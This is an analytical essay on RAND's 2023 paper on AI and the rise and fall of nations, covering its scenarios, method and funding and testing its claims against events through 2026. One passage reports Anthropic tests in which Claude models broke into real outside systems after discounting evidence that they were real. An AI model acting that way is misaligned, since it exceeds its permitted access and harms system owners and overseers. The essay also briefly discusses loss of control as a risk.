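# RAND's 2023 paper "AI and Geopolitics: How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?"

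## What is the paper, and how was it made?

*AI and Geopolitics*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), is a short policy paper on how artificial intelligence might shift power among nations. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that advises governments, published it on 3 November 2023 with the subtitle *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* Its eight authors ask who could end up controlling the development of advanced AI and describe four possibilities: American companies keep the lead, the US government takes over, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, or governments and firms from many countries form a consortium. After discussing these with experts, they conclude that regulation cannot contain AI and that governments should focus on limiting its harm.

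The four are scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures that analysts use to examine assumptions. They are not predictions, and "AI and Geopolitics" assigns them no probabilities.

### RAND, the authors and the format

RAND began by doing research for the US Air Force after the Second World War and turned 75 in 2023. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview from that year, Schneider said RAND had nearly 2,000 staff and over $350 million in annual revenue. Its president, Jason Matheny, had come from the Biden White House, where he led policymaking on technology and national security. Most of RAND's questions come from government sponsors, but Matheny said that RAND owns the results.

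RAND has a long history of using scenarios. Matheny told Schneider that he had once asked Andrew Marshall, one of RAND's best-known early strategists, which of its methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games, not game theory or deterrence theory as Matheny had expected, because they made officials notice they had been relying on unrealistic assumptions. The 2023 paper has a similar purpose, but it is a much lighter exercise than a war game because nobody has to make a decision under pressure.

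The lead author, Barry Pavel, is a national security strategist. According to Warsaw Security Forum's profile *Barry Pavel*, he served on the National Security Council staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama and founded the Scowcroft Center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, before becoming a vice president of RAND. Michael Spirtas, a political scientist, had helped to run RAND's defence research. He moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another government-funded research body, in 2023, the year the paper came out, according to IDA's *Mike Spirtas, Ph.D*. The other six authors are Ivana Ke, James Ryseff, Lea Sabbag, Gregory Smith, Keller Scholl and Domenique Lumpkin. Ke, Sabbag and Smith worked with Pavel again on RAND's 2025 report on the same theme.

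RAND published the paper in its Expert Insights series, which it describes as presenting perspectives on timely policy issues. Older covers in the series, such as that of *U.S. Strategic Competition with China* (Heath, 2021), have "Perspective" as the main word and "expert insights" on the line below. RAND had swapped the two phrases by the time it published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The catalogue prefix "PE" remains from the older name.

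RAND's full research reports, which have the prefix "RR", are a different product. According to the series note in one of them, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), every research report undergoes "rigorous peer review". The note in the 2023 paper includes no such statement. The paper may still have been reviewed, because RAND claims on its *Research Integrity* page to have a quality-assurance process for all its research products. But the text has just four endnotes, and readers should expect an informed argument by specialists, closer to a long essay than to a study.

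### Which division issued it, and who was funding RAND's work on technology

RAND's recommended citation for the paper lists only the corporation as publisher. Writers often credit the paper to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, but the evidence for that is only suggestive.

The 2023 paper may have come from RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. The best evidence is its catalogue number, PE-A3034-1. The 2025 follow-up by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, is numbered RR-A3034-2 and credits that division's Technology and Security Policy Center. The shared number suggests one continuing project, though the project could have changed divisions in the twenty months between the two papers. There is also evidence for a different division, the National Security Research Division, because Pavel headed it and Spirtas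 had been its associate director.

It is unclear which RAND division produced the paper. Neither man's post settles the question, because RAND staff work across divisions. Jim Mitre, for example, led Global and Emerging Risks and also directed a programme inside the National Security Research Division before he became RAND's chief research officer (RAND, 2026). The paper's series, Expert Insights, doesn't settle it either, because library records list one paper in the series, by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues, under Global and Emerging Risks and another, by Posard, Helmus and colleagues, under a division for social and economic research.

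The distinction between the two divisions matters a little because they are funded differently. The National Security Research Division works for government sponsors (RAND, 2026) and houses a federally funded research centre that Pavel also directed. Global and Emerging Risks studies large threats such as advanced AI and engineered biology, and RAND thanks a long list of philanthropic donors for supporting it.

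One prominent such donor in 2023 was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April for a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security, and another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page *RAND Corporation* (2023), he divided the second among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund.

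The two grants total $16 million, less than 5 per cent of a year's revenue at the figure Schneider reported. They mattered because of the freedom they gave RAND. Matheny said that foundation money, along with some open-ended Pentagon work, gave RAND at least as much unconstrained funding in absolute terms as it had in its early years. Neither grant's description mentions *AI and Geopolitics*, and the grants are not evidence of who paid for it.

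### The moment, and the gap the authors saw

The paper came out at the end of a busy week for AI policy. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China attended. ChatGPT had been open to the public for eleven months.

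The authors mention neither the order nor the summit, and they had probably finished writing before the week began. The latest event in their photograph captions is a September 2023 forum for technology executives in Washington, and the latest source dated by month in their endnotes is an October article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Pavel and colleagues began by observing that, since capable chatbots arrived, public debate had "rightly" centred on inequality, lost jobs and the possible extinction of humanity. People had spent less time on how AI might affect relations between states, or which actors might lead its development. Who leads matters for all the other worries, because the leaders will make many of the choices about safety and who shares in the gains.

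This is a fair description of the newspapers in 2023, but it needs qualifying as a description of the research literature. In 2018, Axios reported in *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* on a study that compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine and warned of both great productivity gains and political instability. RAND itself published Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* the same year.

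The closest precursor is *National Power After AI*, published in July 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University institute that Matheny had founded. It opens by criticising analyses that treat AI as a way to make existing aircraft, businesses and nations "10 percent faster and stronger". Over the longer term, it argues, AI will change how nations create power. Pavel and colleagues added the question of control, and framed it in terms of companies and governments that readers at the time would recognise.

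### How the authors framed the problem

One of the paper's two main ideas is that nations could rise or fall depending on how well they "harness and manage" the development of AI. Power would then depend on policy as well as invention, so a country could produce the best models and still lose ground by handling them badly, or invent little and gain by using other people's inventions well.

"AI and Geopolitics" does not define power. National power ordinarily means a state's economic, military and political capacity relative to other states, and the paper's examples fit that meaning. In this sense, no nation rises or falls if AI makes every economy richer at the same rate.

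The paper's other, stranger idea is that states will have to work with a new set of actors, "AI-enabled machines", whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans. "AI and Geopolitics" calls the resulting period "the age of geotechnopolitics", a term it uses once and doesn't define. It seems to mean a period in which technology, besides being something states compete over, starts to change who the competitors are.

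The two ideas concern different technologies, and the paper moves between them with little warning. A state can harness the AI of 2023, and the paper's discussion of fitting AI into workflows and weapons concerns something similar. Machines that match or outdo people in every area would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the 2025 report defines as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can perform. The 2023 paper uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" only once, for a possible later development that governments should prepare for. The paper is similarly loose about computing, referring at different points to computing power, computing resources and data centres. All of these are usually called compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

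### How the authors reached their findings

The authors describe their method in one paragraph of four sentences. They wrote scenarios of how AI development could unfold "in the near term", sorted by who is in control. They then held discussions with "leading technologists, policymakers, and scholars spanning many sectors", who were given the scenarios as a baseline to criticise. They drew their findings, which are grouped under four headings, and four recommendations to governments from these discussions.

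Asking experts to respond to concrete scenarios is a reasonable way to study a subject with almost no data. Specialists can criticize a scenario, and their criticism often reveals an assumption that a general question would have missed. A known drawback is that people who are given four ready-made futures tend to discuss those four. An expert who thought that control would matter less than the price of electricity, for example, would have had to set the exercise aside to say so.

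The paper does not say how many experts took part, who they were, or whether any of them worked at RAND or lived outside the United States. It does not include the questions they were asked. It is unclear whether the experts spoke one at a time or in a group, and whether the published scenarios are the original drafts or versions revised after the criticism. The paper has no statement of limitations.

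Under RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), research teams should report their methods, data, assumptions and limitations "to the greatest extent feasible". Confidentiality could explain why the 2023 paper gives no names, since officials often speak freely only on that condition, but not why it gives no headcount. The 2025 report, a full research report, gives its number of interviews (26) and prints the interview protocol.

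The omissions most weaken the claim about whether China might overtake the United States. "AI and Geopolitics" reports "the consensus from the experts with whom we consulted" that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI, because the United States is better at empowering private-sector innovation. Consensus could mean that all of six people agreed, that most of forty did, or that nobody in a group discussion objected aloud, which are very different amounts of evidence. In the 1950s, RAND researchers developed the Delphi method for such cases, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. Nothing in the paper indicates that RAND used this method or anything like it here.

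The experts' backgrounds matter as much as their number. Their reason is a judgement about the merits of the American system, which a panel drawn mainly from American technology firms and policy circles would be inclined to make. Specialists on Chinese industry might have been less sure, and "AI and Geopolitics" does not say whether any were consulted. The sentence also gives no date or description of what would count as a major new advance, so two experts could have agreed with it while one was thinking of the next chatbot and the other of AGI.

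The sentence is still decent evidence that well-placed people whom RAND could reach in 2023 held this view and were comfortable stating it, but it is poor evidence of how likely a Chinese breakthrough was.

It is also the only finding that the authors attribute to the people they consulted. They present the others in their own voice, including the prospect of AI as a geopolitical actor and the claim that AI lacks the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear technology (chokepoints are inputs with so few suppliers that controlling the inputs determines who can build the technology). The experts may have supplied, endorsed, or disputed these points. The authors use the word "experts" even more loosely when they report "a belief among experts" that the next breakthrough could come from smaller models with novel designs. The endnote cites a *Wired* article about remarks by the chief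 executive of OpenAI.

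## Who controls AI in the four scenarios, and what follows for national power?

Each scenario in "AI and Geopolitics" is a single paragraph, under a title that tells the reader who is in charge.

### The four scenarios

In *U.S. Companies Lead the Way*, the conditions of 2023 continue. The US government leaves AI to private companies and does nothing that changes their behavior. No particular event causes this. Pavel and colleagues attribute it to a long-standing American belief that markets advance technology fastest. Companies direct almost all the research money, engineers keep moving to Silicon Valley, and officials hope to buy the resulting technology. Pavel and colleagues expect government staff to keep lagging behind the engineers in understanding and using AI. They do not say whether the United States ends up stronger or weaker.

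In the *U.S. Government Takeover* scenario, AI advances so fast that fear of catastrophe leads Washington to seize control of its development, perhaps with allies. Through nationalisation and heavy regulation, the US government and partners such as the United Kingdom gain a monopoly over compute, algorithms and talent. "AI and Geopolitics" compares this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to the Apollo programme. Other governments might then start their own programmes, which could become an arms race, and countries unable to develop AI or work it into their economies would suffer.

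"Takeover" here covers both nationalisation, where a laboratory works for the state, and regulation, where it works for its shareholders within limits. The historical comparisons are also loose. Private contractors built much of Apollo's hardware, and the government was the only customer for both projects, whereas AI companies in 2023 already had paying customers around the world.

In *Chinese Surprise*, the telecoms and chip company Huawei, the search company Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, announce a major breakthrough. Officials in rich democracies had been playing down China's progress. The authors give more causes here than in any other scenario. Chinese organisations have become better at absorbing state funding, have data from a huge population and access to large computing facilities, and benefit from "military-civil fusion", a policy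 of sharing resources across industry, academia and government. American leaders come to fear that China will gain a military advantage. The authors don't say whether the fear is justified, or whether the companies or the Chinese state control the result.

In the *Great Power Public-Private Consortium* scenario, governments, companies, universities and civil society groups across the world pool money, data and compute. They test AI systems jointly, and international bodies set standards for responsible use. The result is economic growth alongside safe and equitable AI. Despite the scenario's title, the paragraph describing it names no great power. It also doesn't explain how states that distrust one another came to share a strategic technology, which is what an official trying to bring this about would most need to know.

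### What happens to each country

The table shows what the four paragraphs state about the United States, China and everyone else. A dash means the scenario doesn't cover the point.

| Scenario | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Companies Lead the Way | Government keeps lagging behind its own technology companies | — | — |
| U.S. Government Takeover | Gains a monopoly over AI, shared with chosen partners | — | Partners share the monopoly; other governments start rival programmes; economies that cannot keep up suffer |
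| Chinese Surprise | Leaders fear a Chinese military advantage | Leaps ahead of foreign competitors | — |
| Great Power Public-Private Consortium | — | — | Growth, with no country named |

Half of the table's twelve cells are empty. China has an entry only in the scenario named after it. China is presumably one of the governments that would start a rival programme after an American takeover, but the authors don't say so.

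Most of the filled cells show only who has the technology or how leaders feel about it, not how AI affects national power. The one exception is in the takeover scenario, where countries lose economically because they can neither develop AI nor fit it into their workforces. The paper needed more explanations like this because its subject is the rise and fall of nations.

The gap matters most in the company-led scenario. Later in the paper, Pavel and colleagues say that technology companies compete with governments, shape national economies and politics, and have contributed to polarisation in several countries. If that is right, American companies could win the race while the American state grows weaker, and readers can't tell from the scenario whether this would happen. Pavel and colleagues also suggest that China could do well by building existing AI into its weapons and workflows, but they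 do not connect this to any of the four futures.

### How control might become power

Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang had already worked on the missing step in their 2021 CSET paper, *National Power After AI*. They doubt that anyone can measure national power in general. In 1938, for example, Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in war.

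They argue that a major technology changes the sources of national power. It creates new ones, as when the railway made steel important and the combustion engine made oil important. For AI, these include compute, data, skilled researchers and organisations able to use all three. It also changes the value of assets that states already have. CSET expects population to matter less as machines take over routine mental work and some of the fighting, and scientists to matter more because AI multiplies what each can do.

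A technology can also change what states try to achieve. Before industrialisation, conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to become richer. Afterwards, states could grow richer by raising productivity, so conquest became less attractive. The worry in CSET's paper is that AI will make surveillance cheap and tempt more governments into authoritarian rule. More than 1.5 per cent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police as employees or informers, and software could now do much of that work. States might also use AI-driven propaganda to weaken rivals without a war.

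This account fills some blanks in the table and complicates some entries. A US government that seized the AI industry would own the compute but might use it badly. CSET notes that government supercomputers tend to be specialised for other work and hard to share because of security rules, so commercial cloud services may suit the government better. Organisations also resist change. The US Air Force, for example, preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it directly. China's large population, which helps it in *Chinese Surprise*, provides data, but its labour loses value and the data are of little use until cleaned and labelled. Medium-sized countries can sometimes adopt an innovation faster than large ones, so "other countries" could gain even in a world where American companies lead.

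The CSET account's main weakness is that it doesn't estimate how large the changes will be. An analyst can use it to conclude that population will matter less, but not to judge whether the change is large enough to alter the balance between two particular states. Its authors call it early thinking.

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed the same step for AGI in *Superpowers and AGI*, which assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States or China would gain from it. Its central claim is that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state that had AGI would need to find valuable tasks that it could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail to find them.

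CNAS proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions
- political effects that follow from the rest

Loss of control could hurt the country that built the AGI, and so could the political effects. In the 2023 scenarios, by contrast, whoever controls AI benefits from it or is at least not harmed by it.

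The CNAS report also divides the future into phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. *Chinese Surprise* resembles the phase in which one state is ahead, but CNAS also considers how the other state would respond. It advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, and to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China. A lead that provokes theft or attack may not last long enough to change the balance of power.

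Simulation games provide some evidence suggesting that actors have to keep defending their control of AI, whereas RAND's 2023 paper treats control as settled once someone has it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Teams often reached the goal at the same time, and sometimes the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This evidence is limited because it relies on the recollections of three people who ran the games, and because players risk nothing by attacking.

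### Do the four work as a set?

"AI and Geopolitics" sorts its scenarios by one factor, who controls AI, and leaves out how capable AI becomes and how quickly it spreads. RAND's 2025 report uses two factors. The 2023 scenarios vary both the type of controller (company, government or partnership) and its nationality. Combining these in other ways would produce several futures that the paper omits, such as one in which private Chinese companies lead against their government's wishes.

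Two of the omissions are hard to explain because the authors raise both ideas themselves. They argue later that the ability to build powerful AI applications will become "increasingly diffuse" as computing spreads and free software improves, but they describe no scenario in which nobody is in control. They also argue that AI could become a geopolitical actor with motives of its own, yet humans and their institutions remain in charge in all four scenarios. The experts therefore received scenarios that left out two of the paper's most striking ideas, perhaps because those ideas came up only in the discussions.

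The scenarios can also overlap. *AI and Geopolitics* compares the Chinese breakthrough to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and the American takeover to Apollo, which was in large part the American answer to Soviet successes in space. By that analogy, *Chinese Surprise* could lead to *U.S. Government Takeover*. A takeover that included enough allies would start to resemble a consortium.

The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios and no warning signs that would help an official recognize which future was arriving. A short paper meant to start a discussion doesn't need probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenarios as a way to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely, a practice that goes back to Herman Kahn's work at RAND in the 1960s. Overlap between the scenarios also does little harm in a discussion, and may even help it.

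The reply is weaker on warning signs. The authors didn't just start a discussion; they recommended policies to governments, and a government can hardly prepare for a takeover or a Chinese breakthrough without some idea of what to watch for. One sentence per scenario would have been enough. Brevity doesn't excuse leaving out AI as a controller either, since the authors included a photograph with each scenario.

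### The scenarios and the position in late 2026

Three years after RAND's paper, American companies were still building the most capable models and deciding when to stop. OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

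So far this matches the scenario *U.S. Companies Lead the Way*. But that scenario assumes the government does not change what companies do, which was doubtful by late 2026. In June President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

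On 29 September the administration announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) wrote in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

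It is hard for outsiders to tell how voluntary this is, partly because the framework was unpublished. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which is a stronger description than "asks" or "voluntary".

The other half of the takeover scenario is public ownership. Trump said in June that he was open to the government becoming a part-owner of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give the public a 5 per cent stake in their businesses (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A shareholder with 5 per cent gets a share of the profits but can't normally tell a company what to build.

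Members of Congress have proposed going further. A July proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 4 December there were three more serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

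The toughest of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and that it has one Republican backer. If it passed, the government would have a say over the pace of AI, while companies kept the laboratories, chips and staff. The 2023 paper has no scenario for that arrangement, although the arrangement now looks more likely than either of the American futures the paper describes. American players in the Intelligence Rising games also found partnerships between government and companies easier to achieve than nationalisation.

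The consortium remains the most distant of these futures. According to CNAS, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such talks could reduce the risk of an accident or a war, but they involve no shared laboratory, budget or compute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation in their games usually came only when governments imposed it. If that holds outside the games, a consortium would probably have to wait until governments had much firmer control over their companies.

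## Do its claims about AI as an actor, China and regulation hold up?

The second half of the paper turns from possible futures to findings and advice. Pavel and colleagues think that AI could become an actor in world politics, that the United States and China will lead in different ways, and that technology will keep developing faster than regulation. They also predict an era of "both enlightenment and chaos", which is too broad to test because almost any mixture of good and bad news would confirm it. The other three claims can be tested against events since 2023, and the paper's advice to governments depends on them.

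### AI and its makers as actors

"AI and Geopolitics" argues that AI could be an actor because a system could have "motives and objectives" unlike those of any government or company. It adds that people might not notice the difference in time, because they understand little of how these systems reach their answers or of the knock-on effects of an instruction. The authors give no example or date.

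States and large companies count as geopolitical actors because they control resources, pursue aims for years and can make others bargain with them, so an AI would need more than motives to count as one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems after discounting evidence that the systems were real. The models acted against Anthropic's wishes, but they were pursuing tasks that people had set, and no government had to negotiate with them, so the incidents fall well short of geopolitical agency.

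The paper's claim about companies has held up better. It expected technology firms to challenge governments in new ways, mainly through their influence over information. These firms have since also gained influence over which foreign firms can catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have built safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because those safeguards had improved. The article attributes this to one anonymous source. If the source is right, two private companies helped delay a foreign developer, which governments usually try to do through export controls, or limits on selling goods abroad.

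However, "clash" is the wrong word for much of what companies do, because they work through the government and often with it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes firms using the fear of losing to China to win defence contracts and to argue against regulation. One political fund, backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates.

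### China as an inventor

Events soon tested both the experts' view that a major Chinese advance was "highly unlikely" and the authors' own view that China was unlikely to catch up with the United States in producing breakthroughs.

On 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after the paper appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company was little known, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value on the news, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

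OpenAI had released similar reasoning models four months before R1. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, puts R1 at 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (137) and its o1 of December (143). R1 was surprising because it needed so little computing. By Epoch's estimates, training it took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2023. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month after R1, scored about the same but took nearly ninety times as much computation as R1.

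Later estimates differ on how close China came. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind.

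The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed as well overall as an American model from the previous December. GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored between 95 and 99 per cent on three mathematics tests, so those tests could show almost no gap. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on an unpublished test that involved rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI, an American agency, may not be a neutral judge of Chinese models, but its estimates are close to Epoch's.

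By late 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reports that analysts in July thought Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, could bring China within weeks of the frontier. In December, the best Chinese model ranked only twelfth on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), points out that the firm added harder engineering and science tasks to its tests in October. Kimi K3 had ranked fourth under the old version. The lower rank therefore doesn't prove that China lost ground in those months; the older tests may have hidden an existing gap, as Qi partly believes.

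The experts were right if a major advance means taking the lead, apart from a possible tie in February 2025. But if it also includes showing the world how to train a strong reasoning model cheaply, they were proved wrong within fifteen months.

Their conclusion has held up better than their reason for it, which was American superiority in "empowering private sector innovation". The Chinese developers that came closest, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are also companies, and none of them was among the three organisations named in *Chinese Surprise*. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese contenders against three American champions. China now seems to be held back more by a shortage of advanced chips than by a lack of private sector innovation.

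China has kept up partly by using American technology. In a December 2026 post, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to show that Chinese developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This fits the RAND paper's remark that China has a record of refining technology produced elsewhere. It also makes a seven-month lag a poor guide to how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down, since China would have less to copy.

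### China as an adopter

Pavel and colleagues expected China to do better at building existing AI into its "workflows, weapons, and systems". China's plans fit that expectation. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading applications through industry and never mentions AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the publication that this approach suits China because it has a strong industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips.

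There is less evidence on results. According to Caixin Global's 2026 summary of the Stanford index, the United States leads in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment, while China leads in research publications and robots. Robots are a form of integration, but a factory robot can weld car doors without using anything researchers in 2026 would call AI.

Although the US has the best models, only about a quarter of its businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. The low overall share supports the paper's general point that inventing AI and getting it widely used are separate achievements. Without a comparable Chinese figure, it doesn't support the paper's expectation that China would be better at using AI.

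The paper may have underestimated American effort on AI weapons. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But a request shows only what the Pentagon wanted to spend, and neither the American nor the Chinese military publishes how well its systems work together.

### Regulation and the missing chokepoints

The paper gives three reasons why governments will stay behind the companies they regulate: policymaking is slow, public salaries can't compete for scarce talent, and officials don't agree on whether or how to regulate AI. Governments have since understood the technology better than this suggests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. For comparison, the agency ran American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which requires the companies' cooperation. But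 the assessment still came after anyone could download GLM-5.2.

The more important argument is that denial, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of others' hands, will fail if governments rely on it alone. More people will be able to build powerful applications as computing power grows, models become more efficient and free software improves, and nobody can predict where the next advance will come from. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling a few scarce inputs, but data and computing power are "widely available to companies large and small". The paper therefore recommends that governments also pursue resilience, which means reducing the harm a capability does once others have it.

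"AI and Geopolitics" argues with varying force that AI is hard to control. It says that AI "cannot be contained through regulation", but also that control will be "comparatively difficult" and that hardware controls won't be enough "in the long run". It even suggests controls on the spread of certain highly capable models, which is a form of denial. The cautious claim that denial is insufficient is much easier to defend than the claim that AI has no chokepoints.

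The Biden administration had already acted on the opposite belief in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, names RAND's president, Jason Matheny, among the people whose work led to those controls. RAND's researchers may disagree with its president, but the paper should have discussed a policy that had been in place for a year.

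The first full statement of the opposing case came three months after the paper. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, separate the inputs that RAND had grouped together. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use doesn't stop another's. Chips are physical objects, and this gives compute four useful properties:

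- **Detectability.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that consumes a great deal of power.
- **Excludability.** A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiability.** Regulators can measure and verify how much computing power someone has.
- **Concentration.** A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

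A government that controls chips could therefore see who can build advanced AI, influence who does, and enforce rules against reckless projects. But Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability needs, that some small specialised models are dangerous, and that controls encourage smuggling.

#### What the chip controls did

The record of US chip controls supports both sides. Chinese companies kept training competitive models for years, partly by renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this only in November 2026, with a rule it says is meant to stop firms from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered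 in China or with parent companies there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

A loophole this large shows how hard control is, but chips still matter, judging by the reaction to its closing. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Z.ai's delayed flagship could slip into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed people within weeks of the rule, and the companies may find ways around it.

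The cost of training the best models is a stronger objection to the paper's claim that compute is widely available. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending, though not all of it for AI, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Z.ai had raised around $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer. A small firm can rent enough computing to run or adapt a good model, but only a handful of companies can afford to train the best ones.

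The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because *U.S. Government Takeover* assumes a monopoly over compute, which would be very hard to achieve if AI had no controllable inputs. The authors don't mention this conflict.

#### Why capability spreads anyway

A defender of the paper can reply that chip controls don't limit what people learn to do with chips. Developers can get around the controls by making models more efficient, as R1 showed. In November 2026, Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Theft and distillation are other ways around the controls.

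Open-weight release matters most, because the developer publishes a finished model's parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in Epoch AI's index. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

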